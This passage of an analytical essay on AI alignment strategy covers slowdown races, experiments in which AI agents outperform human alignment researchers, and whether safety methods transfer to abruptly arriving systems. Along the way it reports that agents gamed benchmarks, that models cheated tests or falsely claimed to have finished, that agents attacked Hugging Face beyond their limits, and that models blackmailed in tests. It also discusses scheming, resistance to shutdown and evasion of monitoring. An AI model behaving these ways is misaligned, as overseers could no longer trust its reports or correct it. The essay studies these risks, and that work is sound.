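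The waiting period covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic could use the new model for alignment in the meantime. Fifty thousand expert-level AI workers would do about 1,900 researcher-years of work in 14 days, and between 8,000 and 12,000 in 60 to 90 days. Even in the shorter wait, they could do about three quarters as much work as the whole field had done by 2025. In practice that work would be worth much less, because many experiments take longer than two weeks and Anthropic would need to have the projects ready.

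Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company acting alone can slow down only by as much as it is ahead if it wants to keep its place. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead".

To go further, rivals have to slow down together. Each may prefer to slow down if it expects the other to, although people often assume they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country races, you have a reason to race too. But if it holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction,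 which may easily outweigh the benefit of winning. A credible sign that one country is willing to slow down can therefore lead the other to slow down too.

The example fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side may race regardless. Carlsmith also lists ways restraint could do more harm than good. It could concentrate power in whoever enforces it or let authoritarian governments get ahead. It could also let unused advances build up and then reach an unprepared society all at once. A rule that stopped nearly all AI research would also stop much of the alignment research the extra time was for. Carlsmith still wants people to build the means to slow down, so they can use them if stronger evidence of danger appears.

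### Getting companies to spend the labour on alignment

Doubling the AI labour in the short-window world adds 2.4 points to the overall chance of success, the largest gain in the table. A company could do this by raising alignment's share of its AI workforce from 5% to 10%, but it could just as easily halve the labour by cutting that share.

There is good reason to doubt that companies would make this choice, since capabilities research brings in revenue and keeps them competitive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies racing for customers and investors shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. Anthropic has been public since November. The Straits Times describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure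 on AI companies.

Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes others race harder. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think the effect makes up for the harder race.

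The race to the top also works best for practices that people outside a company can see. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company lets in outside evaluators, but not what fraction of its AI agents worked on alignment last month. Companies would have to publish that figure, or let evaluators check it, before they could compete on it.

Staff and attention also matter. Anthropic used its delay to move people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. So a company can turn extra time into safety work, though fixing security problems is much easier to organise than alignment research. One critic of Carlsmith's approach pointed out that a company that did everything right might be able to safely use far more capable AI than it can with its actual staff and procedures. Better procedures can therefore keep the window open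 longer with the same AI.

### Finding danger without a cure

Some research can lengthen the window even if it solves nothing because, as Carlsmith points out, evidence of danger can help persuade people to stop. For example, a convincing demonstration that a common training method produces schemers might be worth more than a partial fix, which a developer could use as a reason to carry on.

Such evidence can also make cooperation possible. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the greatest obstacle is a country that doesn't believe in the risk. If evidence convinces that country, both have a reason to hold back as long as the other does.

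The Hugging Face attack suggests that evidence of danger can quickly lead to calls for a slowdown. The attack took place in July, and by September the head of a rival company was citing it as a reason to slow the whole industry. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his essay, according to Karpf. But the attack had a real victim, and a laboratory result may not have the same effect. The action that followed has been modest so far, and Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its training run as a precaution, not because of any incident. Carlsmith warns that badly judged efforts at restraint can cause a backlash, so evidence that people consider exaggerated could even make a slowdown harder.

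### How the work could backfire

Tools that speed up alignment research may speed up capabilities research too. Hobbhahn expects research automation to look fairly similar in most fields, so a system that can run a months-long alignment project can probably run a capabilities project as well. Pipelines for a specific safety task, such as checking whether a monitor would collude, carry less of this risk because they have few other uses.

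If a new tool makes alignment researchers 20% more productive but shortens the window by 10%, total alignment work still rises by 8%. If it shortens the window by 20%, the total falls by 4%, and people also lose time for everything that AI can't speed up.

Carlsmith replies that safety researchers don't have to make AI labour available any sooner and can concentrate on using it well once it exists. He adds that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers can make little difference to the pace. This is convincing for a small group outside the companies, but less so for researchers inside a leading company, whose colleagues can adopt a useful tool the same day.

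Starting too early can also waste effort. Carlsmith accepts that people may spend months automating a task that the next model would have made easy to automate. The slow preparations that Hobbhahn lists, such as physical security and agreement on the use of computing power, mostly avoid this problem.

A company could also justify building more dangerous systems by saying that AI will solve alignment later, and people who expect AI to take over alignment work may neglect what humans have to do first. Carlsmith admits that both could happen, but he doesn't think a plan is bad just because people might misuse it. He wants detailed plans for handing the work over instead of a general promise that AI will take care of it. Such a plan could include the tests a model must pass before it does alignment research, the share of computing power it will then get, and the results that would make the company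 stop.

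## How far automated researchers already replace human ones

The concentration argument assumes that AI systems will redo most present human alignment work in time for people to use it. There was little evidence for or against this assumption until 2026. Since then, several groups have compared AI agents with human researchers on the same research tasks. The agents now beat people at raising a score that people have defined. They are weaker at deciding what the score should measure, and much of alignment research has no reliable score.

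### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic published the first large comparison of automated and human researchers in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, a model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher and the student were both small open models, but the student was eight times as large.

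They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student achieves when it learns from the correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, a student that reaches 75% by learning only from the teacher's answers has a PGR of 0.75. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

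Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days (800 agent-hours) and reached 0.97. They came up with ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code on a forum. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents because they had about seven times as many working hours as two people on eight-hour days, and because the people were tuning known methods instead of inventing new ones. The human week would still have cost about $17,000 before computing, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study. The agents did far more research for a similar amount of money, and this comparison matters most for the concentration argument.

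The agents' ideas only sometimes carried over to new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on judging maths answers and computer code. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they set it up badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit quirks of the models and data at hand.

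The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the teacher. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out the answers to some test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. When the researchers blocked these methods, the agents found others.

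People therefore still had to design the test and catch the cheating. They also gave each agent a different starting direction. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that the only meaningful human role in the research had been proposing directions.

### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

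Four months later, even that role looked less important. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten well-known problems, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to invent a training method that would fix it in a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

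The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five public benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the researchers kept secret. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every problem, in audits where another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

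For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They averaged two and a half years in the field, and each had published on at least one of the ten problems. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero after those that damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

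Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas were useful starting points. In 30 runs, the agents had to start by implementing a human idea faithfully, and could then change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

But every run started with a survey of published human research, and the agents kept close to it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach. Without the survey, the share of the gap that the agents closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this compares only two runs. One more human idea may add little when an agent has already read dozens. The result is weaker evidence about a new problem with no literature, where early human work could still help later AI research.

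The human researchers were also at a serious disadvantage because they submitted an idea and never learned how well it worked, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The automated result also looks better than it is because it is the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be roughly 2.6 standard deviations too high, compared with about one for the highest of four human scores. Results on the secret benchmark show that the methods did improve the models, but the comparison with people is still unfair.

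The check on general abilities was also loose, since it could miss any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions for all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 points for half of them. A developer would want to know much more before using such a method on a product.

Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work between people and AI. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would then refine those methods. A second version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes the limits clearer, including in its title, which restricts the claim to well-characterized failures.

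They found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### A trial on an unfinished Claude model

In most of this work, AI agents improved models much weaker than they were. In a safe-automation window, AI researchers would have to help align models stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues tried a modest version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides.

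Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If a few days of AI work can replace even part of a developer's usual alignment training, a short window for automating alignment work could be more useful than its length suggests.

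However, the score covers only the ten problems, and Sonnet 5 was working directly towards good results in the audits used to calculate it. A model could do well in these audits and still have a problem they don't cover. Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training with rewards) on other tasks. This is a serious gap because Hubinger worries most about misalignment that arises when developers train models to pursue long-term goals.

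People had also identified all ten problems before the agents started. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no target when a problem is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some problems may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take much longer than half an hour. In that case, AI could speed up alignment research but speed up capabilities research more.

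### How honest agents could produce a false assurance

All these results depend on a score that people have good reason to trust. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that without such a score, automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research are scheming.

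They imagine a sequence in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment of how likely it is that the next system isn't scheming. If the result is good enough, the developer deploys that system. An assessment can go wrong because some of the research behind it is wrong, or because people combine sound research incorrectly.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge badly in some systematic way. Adding more reviewers may not help, because they could all make the same mistake. Proving a theorem is not hard to supervise in this sense, because it has clear criteria. Neither is identifying a bus in a photo, because people can do it easily even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus.

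Measuring alignment is one of these tasks. Nobody can safely test what a powerful AI would do with its power, so researchers have to study weaker models or staged situations and then decide what the results imply about the powerful one. An agent can run such an experiment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Combining evidence is another. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a schemer would pass every test as easily as an honest model. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and an eleventh paper with the same assumption would barely change it.

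Copies of one model may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because they have the same training and people may have rewarded them for the same mistakes. They can also produce so many papers that it is hard to tell which ones depend on each other.

There are other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training a model to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually, some of its arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

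Science usually recovers from mistakes because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity undermined it. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the first clear sign that they were wrong to judge a system safe could be a catastrophe caused by that system.

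Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often AI research misleads people, and they accept that human research contains many of the same errors. They cite evidence that current models mislead people when a task is hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. But people caught these errors, so the figures don't measure how many others went unnoticed.

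The Anthropic experiments don't settle the argument, because the researchers chose problems where success could be measured. In April, people could still understand the agents' solutions, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. Wen and colleagues expect this to change if developers train AI researchers only to get good results.

If people can't trust much of the AI research, they should count less of it as useful work. In the three-world example, if only 5% of AI labour is usable, the usable amount falls from 100 times all human work to 5 times in the long-window world, and from 3 times to 0.15 times in the short-window world. The long-window world's share of the value then rises from 2% to 15% and the short-window world's from 27% to 48%, while the no-window world's falls from 71% to 37%. Present human work keeps more of its value in the long-window world, and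 the short-window world becomes much more like the no-window world. This assumes that people can tell which 5% to use, and if they can't, the rest may do harm.

### Research that people can check only by argument

Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can judge mostly by argument, however much or little imagination it requires. An example would be a theory of how future AI might become dangerous, at least until such an AI exists. Einstein's theory of relativity wouldn't count, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because it made testable predictions.

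He is more optimistic about automating experimental research, partly because researchers can look inside AI models and run tests at computer speed. This gives them much better access to their subject than most neuroscientists have. But both Anthropic experiments were among the easiest examples even of this kind of research. The agents had a number to improve, whereas scientists usually also have to interpret surprising results and decide which experiment to run next.

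Carlsmith thinks people could probably build an alignment MVP mostly by doing more experiments of the kind they already do, but that judging whether it is safe would still require some conceptual work. To improve that work through experiments, he suggests, among other things, planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets those people do better. Bowkis and colleagues also want to test oversight methods on problems with known answers. They are less hopeful about existing methods, which usually break a question into smaller ones without a good way to combine uncertain, related answers.

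AI is already fairly good at some conceptual reasoning. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested models on rating arguments, keeping their beliefs consistent and answering questions about decision theory. Random guessing scores zero, and they estimate that the highest realistic score is about 91. In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the highest realistic score on the argument-rating task in about a year.

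The index weakens the view that humans will keep doing the conceptual work for a long time. But it tests how well models judge arguments that someone else has written, not whether they can produce an important new one. Also, one researcher rated nearly all of the arguments and others independently rated only some, so a model that closely matches her judgement could share her mistakes.

### Turning a worry into a question

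Researchers also have difficult work to do before they can run an experiment. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. For example, someone worried about deceptive AI has to define deception exactly enough to test for it, then make sure the test captures their original concern. Africa says his team hadn't found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas.

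In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all fully specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Over 18 months, he expected using AI as a sparring partner to improve problem formulation at most about twofold, though he admitted he had little quantitative evidence for this second forecast. If he is right, cheap AI labour makes people who can choose good problems more valuable, because agents can quickly act on each good choice.

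Several groups have since tested parts of this forecast. AI does very well when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models eight open-ended research tasks. A separate AI wrote all the code, so the tasks tested how well participants chose experiments and learned from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The computing-time estimate is rough, and the plausible range runs from slightly more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, which much alignment research doesn't.

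AI does worse when it has to set the problem itself. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent based on Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to build benchmarks for AI researchers. Without human guidance, the agent made one so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. With guidance, it built benchmarks about whether scientists' replies to reviewers resolve their objections. Opus 5 scored 83 when the agent had one sentence of human direction to work from, and 66 when it had a detailed plan and a list of sources.

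On another benchmark, which tests whether models avoid research ideas already known to fail, Opus 5 scored 91 on the version built with brief human direction and 84 on the version built with detailed direction. People also helped on a third benchmark by giving advice partway through. An AI reviewer checked that the harder versions were still valid, because an agent can make a test harder by making it impossible. The unaided result comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues expect it to improve with better models. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that people are useful for building the tests that Anthropic's agents need.

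Choosing between research proposals is difficult for both people and AI. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers compared pairs of proposals written by Claude. Before they discussed their views, they agreed an estimated 53% of the time. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs where the researchers were confident and saw a clear difference, and agreement on those pairs was 77%. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance.

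With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 points. The low agreement before discussion also means that human taste isn't a very reliable standard. But AI self-assessment isn't reliable yet either. According to *rTaste* (2026), tests on coding tasks have found agents overconfident about their own success even when the criteria were clear.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger comparison, found that models were better at finding a promising area than at deciding what to do in it. It compared over 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that research communities later published. The proposals fell well short, mainly because of the concrete approaches they suggested. This method could penalise an AI for having better ideas than the community. However, experts who reviewed a selection without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared,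 so those ideas were unusual mostly because they were weaker.

These findings are compatible. Opus 5.5 designs excellent experiments when it has a fixed problem and a score that soon shows whether an idea worked. The weakness in *IdeaTaste* comes earlier, in turning a broad area into something specific to test. Africa's forecast has held up fairly well for that step, though most of the period it covers is still to come.

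OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they produced, and over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In June, Anthropic likewise said Claude matched skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

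### Which human work is already replaceable

The evidence that agents can replace human researchers is strongest for work that has a clear score and takes only hours to test. This includes tuning known methods, running specified experiments and proposing simple fixes for problems that already have good benchmarks. Agents can now do much of this for a few dollars an hour, so a researcher who spends a year on it by hand will probably add little, even if there is no window.

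People are still better than agents at finding failures that nobody has measured, building tests for them and noticing when an agent has cheated. This work has probably become more valuable, because agents can now use a new benchmark to try 150 solutions in two days. Researchers used to use a benchmark mainly to measure how bad a problem was, and they might need months to try a few solutions. The faster search also helps in a no-window world, as long as today's agents remain safe enough to use.

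It is less clear how long this advantage will last. Since December 2025, the computing efficiency of the best models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. At either rate, AI could soon overtake people on more of these tasks. A researcher who expects a long window should therefore choose a test that is ready in six months over a similar one that takes three years.

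Nobody has shown that AI can replace people in original conceptual research, in alignment projects that last months without a reliable measure of progress, or in combining evidence about a dangerous system to judge soundly whether to deploy it. The experiments so far don't show that AI will fail at this work, but they give little support for assuming that it will do a hundred times as much of it as people have.

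## Whether results on today's models carry over to a dangerous system that arrives abruptly

Human work done now helps in a no-window world only if it still holds for the dangerous system that eventually arrives. A test for hidden objectives might work on every model of 2026 and still miss the hidden objectives of that system. Without a window, there will be no automated researchers to build a better test.

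Cotton-Barratt's 2015 formula includes a factor, n, for how relevant today's work is to a later problem. The three-world example left n out, so it in effect assumed that today's work is equally relevant in every world, which is probably wrong. If there is a window for automating alignment research, the results of human work mainly have to carry over to the first AIs that do this research, which may closely resemble current models and can help repair whatever stops working. Without a window, the results have to carry over to the dangerous system itself.

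Suppose work is only a fraction n as relevant in the no-window world as in the other two. The value of extra work there then falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × n. This is less than the short-window world's 0.075 when n is below 0.375, but less than the long-window world's 0.005 only when n is below about 0.025. Transfer therefore has to be much worse to justify preparing for a long window than to justify preparing for a short one.

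If the window is missing because a company spends its AI labour on other things, the dangerous system is probably a close descendant of models people have already studied, so results should carry over to it more easily than to a system that arrives abruptly.

### A jump or a new kind of system

A dangerous system could arrive abruptly even if it is built with current methods. Developers would still train a large network to predict text and then train it further with feedback and rewards, but one training run, or a few weeks of AI-driven improvement, would make it much more capable than anyone expected. The system could instead use a learning method that current models don't use.

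Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) treats AI methods as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind language models, from 2017. Chatbots trained on human feedback followed in 2022, and models that reason in writing before they answer followed in 2024. A new kind of system would share with today's models every method that came before the two branched apart. Many critics of language models think the field went wrong at the transformer, so the system they expect might still use deep learning.

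The essay uses Lindy's law to estimate how soon a new kind of system could appear. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T, and the chance that it ends within t years is t/(t + T). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Deep learning is 16 years old, so the chance of an advance that large reaches 25% in a little over five years. The method is crude, but it makes it hard to dismiss a new kind of system as a distant problem.

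Forethought thinks that if superintelligence comes early, it is especially likely to come from present methods. Work on today's models is therefore more likely to carry over to a system that arrives abruptly in 2028 than to one that arrives abruptly in 2045 after a long stall.

### Why Byrnes expects a sudden new kind

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the most detailed case for expecting a new kind of system. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack. His evidence is that humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which is simple enough to fit in a rather small genome and which nobody redesigned for each task. He expects somebody to rediscover the method eventually, and calls the result brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence).

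He thinks the method would need very little computing power, perhaps one consumer gaming chip to train a system of human ability from scratch. He also thinks it would need very little further research. He guesses that once the new kind of system does anything impressive, superintelligence would be 0 to 30 person-years of work away. In the *AI 2027* scenario, language models need millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap.

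The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. A language model picks up much of human knowledge by copying text, so it becomes useful long before it can go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's developers needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it. On this view, the new kind of system looks unimpressive for years and then overtakes everyone within two years, or possibly a single training run.

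If so, there would be no window for getting alignment research from the new kind of system. By the time it could contribute, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it than solving alignment. Its developers might still be testing it when it became dangerous. Byrnes thinks they could slow down by months at best, and only if one group had a large lead and kept its methods secret.

The obvious objection to an abrupt arrival is that progress usually has a bottleneck. If copying a system or running it faster easily makes it more capable, developers should do that while it is still worse than humans. Byrnes agrees that smooth progress requires something to limit the pace, but he can't think of anything that would hold back a brain-like system after it became impressive and before it became superhuman. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has built such a system and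 its bottlenecks may be hard to foresee.

### Why good behaviour might not carry over

Byrnes doesn't think current models are secretly plotting. In *Foom & Doom 2*, his explanation for why they behave well is also his reason for not expecting a new kind of system to behave well.

He gives a rough guess at how each stage of training raises a model's chance of solving a hard mathematics problem. Before any training, the chance that it would write the correct proof might be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Learning to predict human text raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and practice on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Learning from text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase. The model's abilities therefore come mostly from imitating people, and people who act kindly usually aren't preparing to betray someone.

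Human feedback then selects among behaviours the model already has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of them are nice and stay nice, 2% are nice only until an opportunity for betrayal appears, and 38% are rude or incoherent. Feedback can remove the last group, but the first two look the same, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1. Training on tasks where only success counts could worsen the ratio, because deceit sometimes leads to success. Byrnes cites users who found in 2025 that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than the previous generation.

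A brain-like system wouldn't copy people at all, so it would have no existing good behaviour to select from. It would get its aims from its reward function, the computer code that scores what it does. It would learn what people want, but knowing this wouldn't make it want the same things. Developers could use human ratings as the reward, as they do now, but Byrnes thinks this would fail. In language models, feedback makes gentle adjustments, and pushing it too hard produces nonsense. In a brain-like system, the reward would have to build all the behaviour, and a system that avoids getting caught could earn the same ratings as one that avoids doing harm.

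Tests would also go out of date. Byrnes expects the system to keep learning as it works, so by June it would differ from the system that passed an evaluation in March. Using a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one would become harder too. If the stronger AI has spent six months building up its own understanding of a business, the weaker one can't judge a single decision without first learning much of what the stronger one learned.

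### What Byrnes thinks is worth doing now

He wants people to work out technical alignment and procedures for testing a system in isolation before the new kind of system seems relevant. He researches how the brain produces compassion and the wish to follow social norms. He guesses that the genome does this with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he wants to find out what those lines are. If he is right about the kind of system coming, someone will eventually have to write its reward function, and nobody yet knows what to put in it.

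This research, too, depends on a guess about the future. If the new kind of system learns from rewards but isn't much like a brain, work on reward functions should still be useful, but work on the details of human social instincts may not be. A solution also has to reach whoever builds the system. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and groups could build it once the method is known, so a technique that only a few large companies understand might not reach the developer who needs it.

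In early 2026 Byrnes discussed his views again with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He admitted that what language models can now do would probably have surprised him, and withdrew his old claim that they would "plateau". He now says that they will keep improving but never match the brain in some respects. For example, he doubts that millions of them, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years without new data, would build up a science as humans did. He put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, but called preparing for more powerful language models "a perfectly good activity".

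Byrnes also thought that language models struggle more the further they get from anything people have done, but that has become harder to defend. His 2025 essay used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how an answer can stay hidden for a long time despite a large prize. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model proved it this November. The proof doesn't refute the thought experiment about the sealed world, which concerns building new knowledge on new knowledge for centuries. But present methods can clearly go much further beyond existing work than Byrnes suggested, which makes it more likely that a dangerous system will come from them.

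Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. That may also bring a new kind of system closer. Byrnes had already considered that language models might discover their own successor. He thought this would change little, because people would still have to align whatever came next.

### Greenblatt's reply

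Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, thinks that many or most of the techniques he works on would carry over to a system like MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns by planning and reward. He said that interpretability, control and training on human feedback "straightforwardly" transfer. He also expects any transition to be gradual, because developers would probably build language models into the new system and would have weaker versions of it before the dangerous one.

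There is some historical support for his view. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that human feedback could train agents in video games and simulated robots, and the technique later became a standard part of making chatbots. So at least one alignment method has carried over through a change in the kind of AI as large as the one Byrnes has in mind, though that change was in the opposite direction.

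But that system was a harmless chatbot, and researchers had years to adapt the method. They could still use human feedback on a brain-like system without making it safe. Control should work better, since it doesn't depend on the system's motives. But it needs a trusted model to monitor the system and time to set up, and Byrnes expects to have neither. The two disagree more about whether there will be early, weaker versions to practise on than about the techniques themselves.

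### Soares's sharp left turn

A jump in abilities could break alignment even without a new kind of system. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI expects that an AI will at some point become good at fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour won't extend to these new situations. He calls this the "sharp left turn". It needn't involve an AI improving itself, just as humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

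Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in many games. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters switch it off and to avoid stripping a landscape bare, and it answers moral questions well. The company has also trained it out of wishful thinking. When the AI's abilities increase sharply, the training against wishful thinking still works, but the training to accept being switched off fails.

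Soares argues that almost every task teaches the same lessons about thinking accurately, and the world corrects anyone who gets them wrong. But nothing corrects an AI in the same way for having the wrong goal, because it can pursue almost any goal intelligently. Most goals also give it a reason to avoid being switched off, so clear thinking works against training it to accept shutdown. He compares this with human evolution, where natural selection got people to have children by making them enjoy sex, but people invented condoms once they understood how sex led to children.

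One objection is that developers, unlike natural selection, can see the problem coming and change the training. Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance. Byrnes, who shares much of his pessimism, adds that natural selection could influence people's wishes only through their innate drives, while developers can write an AI's drives directly, which removes a step where things can go wrong.

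Others replied that a larger organisation, such as a government, would have a slightly weaker AI first and could use it to stop any single system from taking control of the future. Soares answered that humans overtook other animals quite suddenly on measures such as flying speed and carrying capacity. This shows that a sudden jump in capability is possible, but we can't infer much about how likely one is from a single example.

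Another reply is that current models learn about human goals from the same text that gives them their abilities, so their grasp of those goals and their abilities may extend to new situations together. Soares had already predicted that AIs would do better on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. When people objected that nothing could then prove him wrong, he said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't say in advance which thresholds.

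Proving the Riemann hypothesis seems a fair candidate, and it hasn't come with a general collapse of good behaviour. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were very capable and ignored the limits people had set, so recent events don't clearly favour either side. In a follow-up, Soares reviewed the research proposals of the time to explain why he considered the problem neglected.

### Where Hubinger expects methods to stop working

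Evan Hubinger raises a narrower concern in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and it is easier to check. Today's methods work by trial and error. People see a model misbehave, change the training and look again. This requires them to tell good behaviour from bad, which they mostly still can. They may need AI help to read long transcripts, but only because of the length.

More capable models could also behave badly in different ways. Hubinger thinks of a language model as able to play many characters, and of further training as selecting the ones that do well. Suppose one character is a clumsy villain from science fiction and another is the model's best prediction of a real misaligned superintelligence. A weak model plays the superintelligence too badly for training to favour it, but once a model can play it well, training that rewards success starts to favour it over the villain.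 Models that resort to blackmail in tests seem to him closer to the villain. If he is right, practice at catching models like these may not prepare researchers to catch one that acts like the superintelligence.

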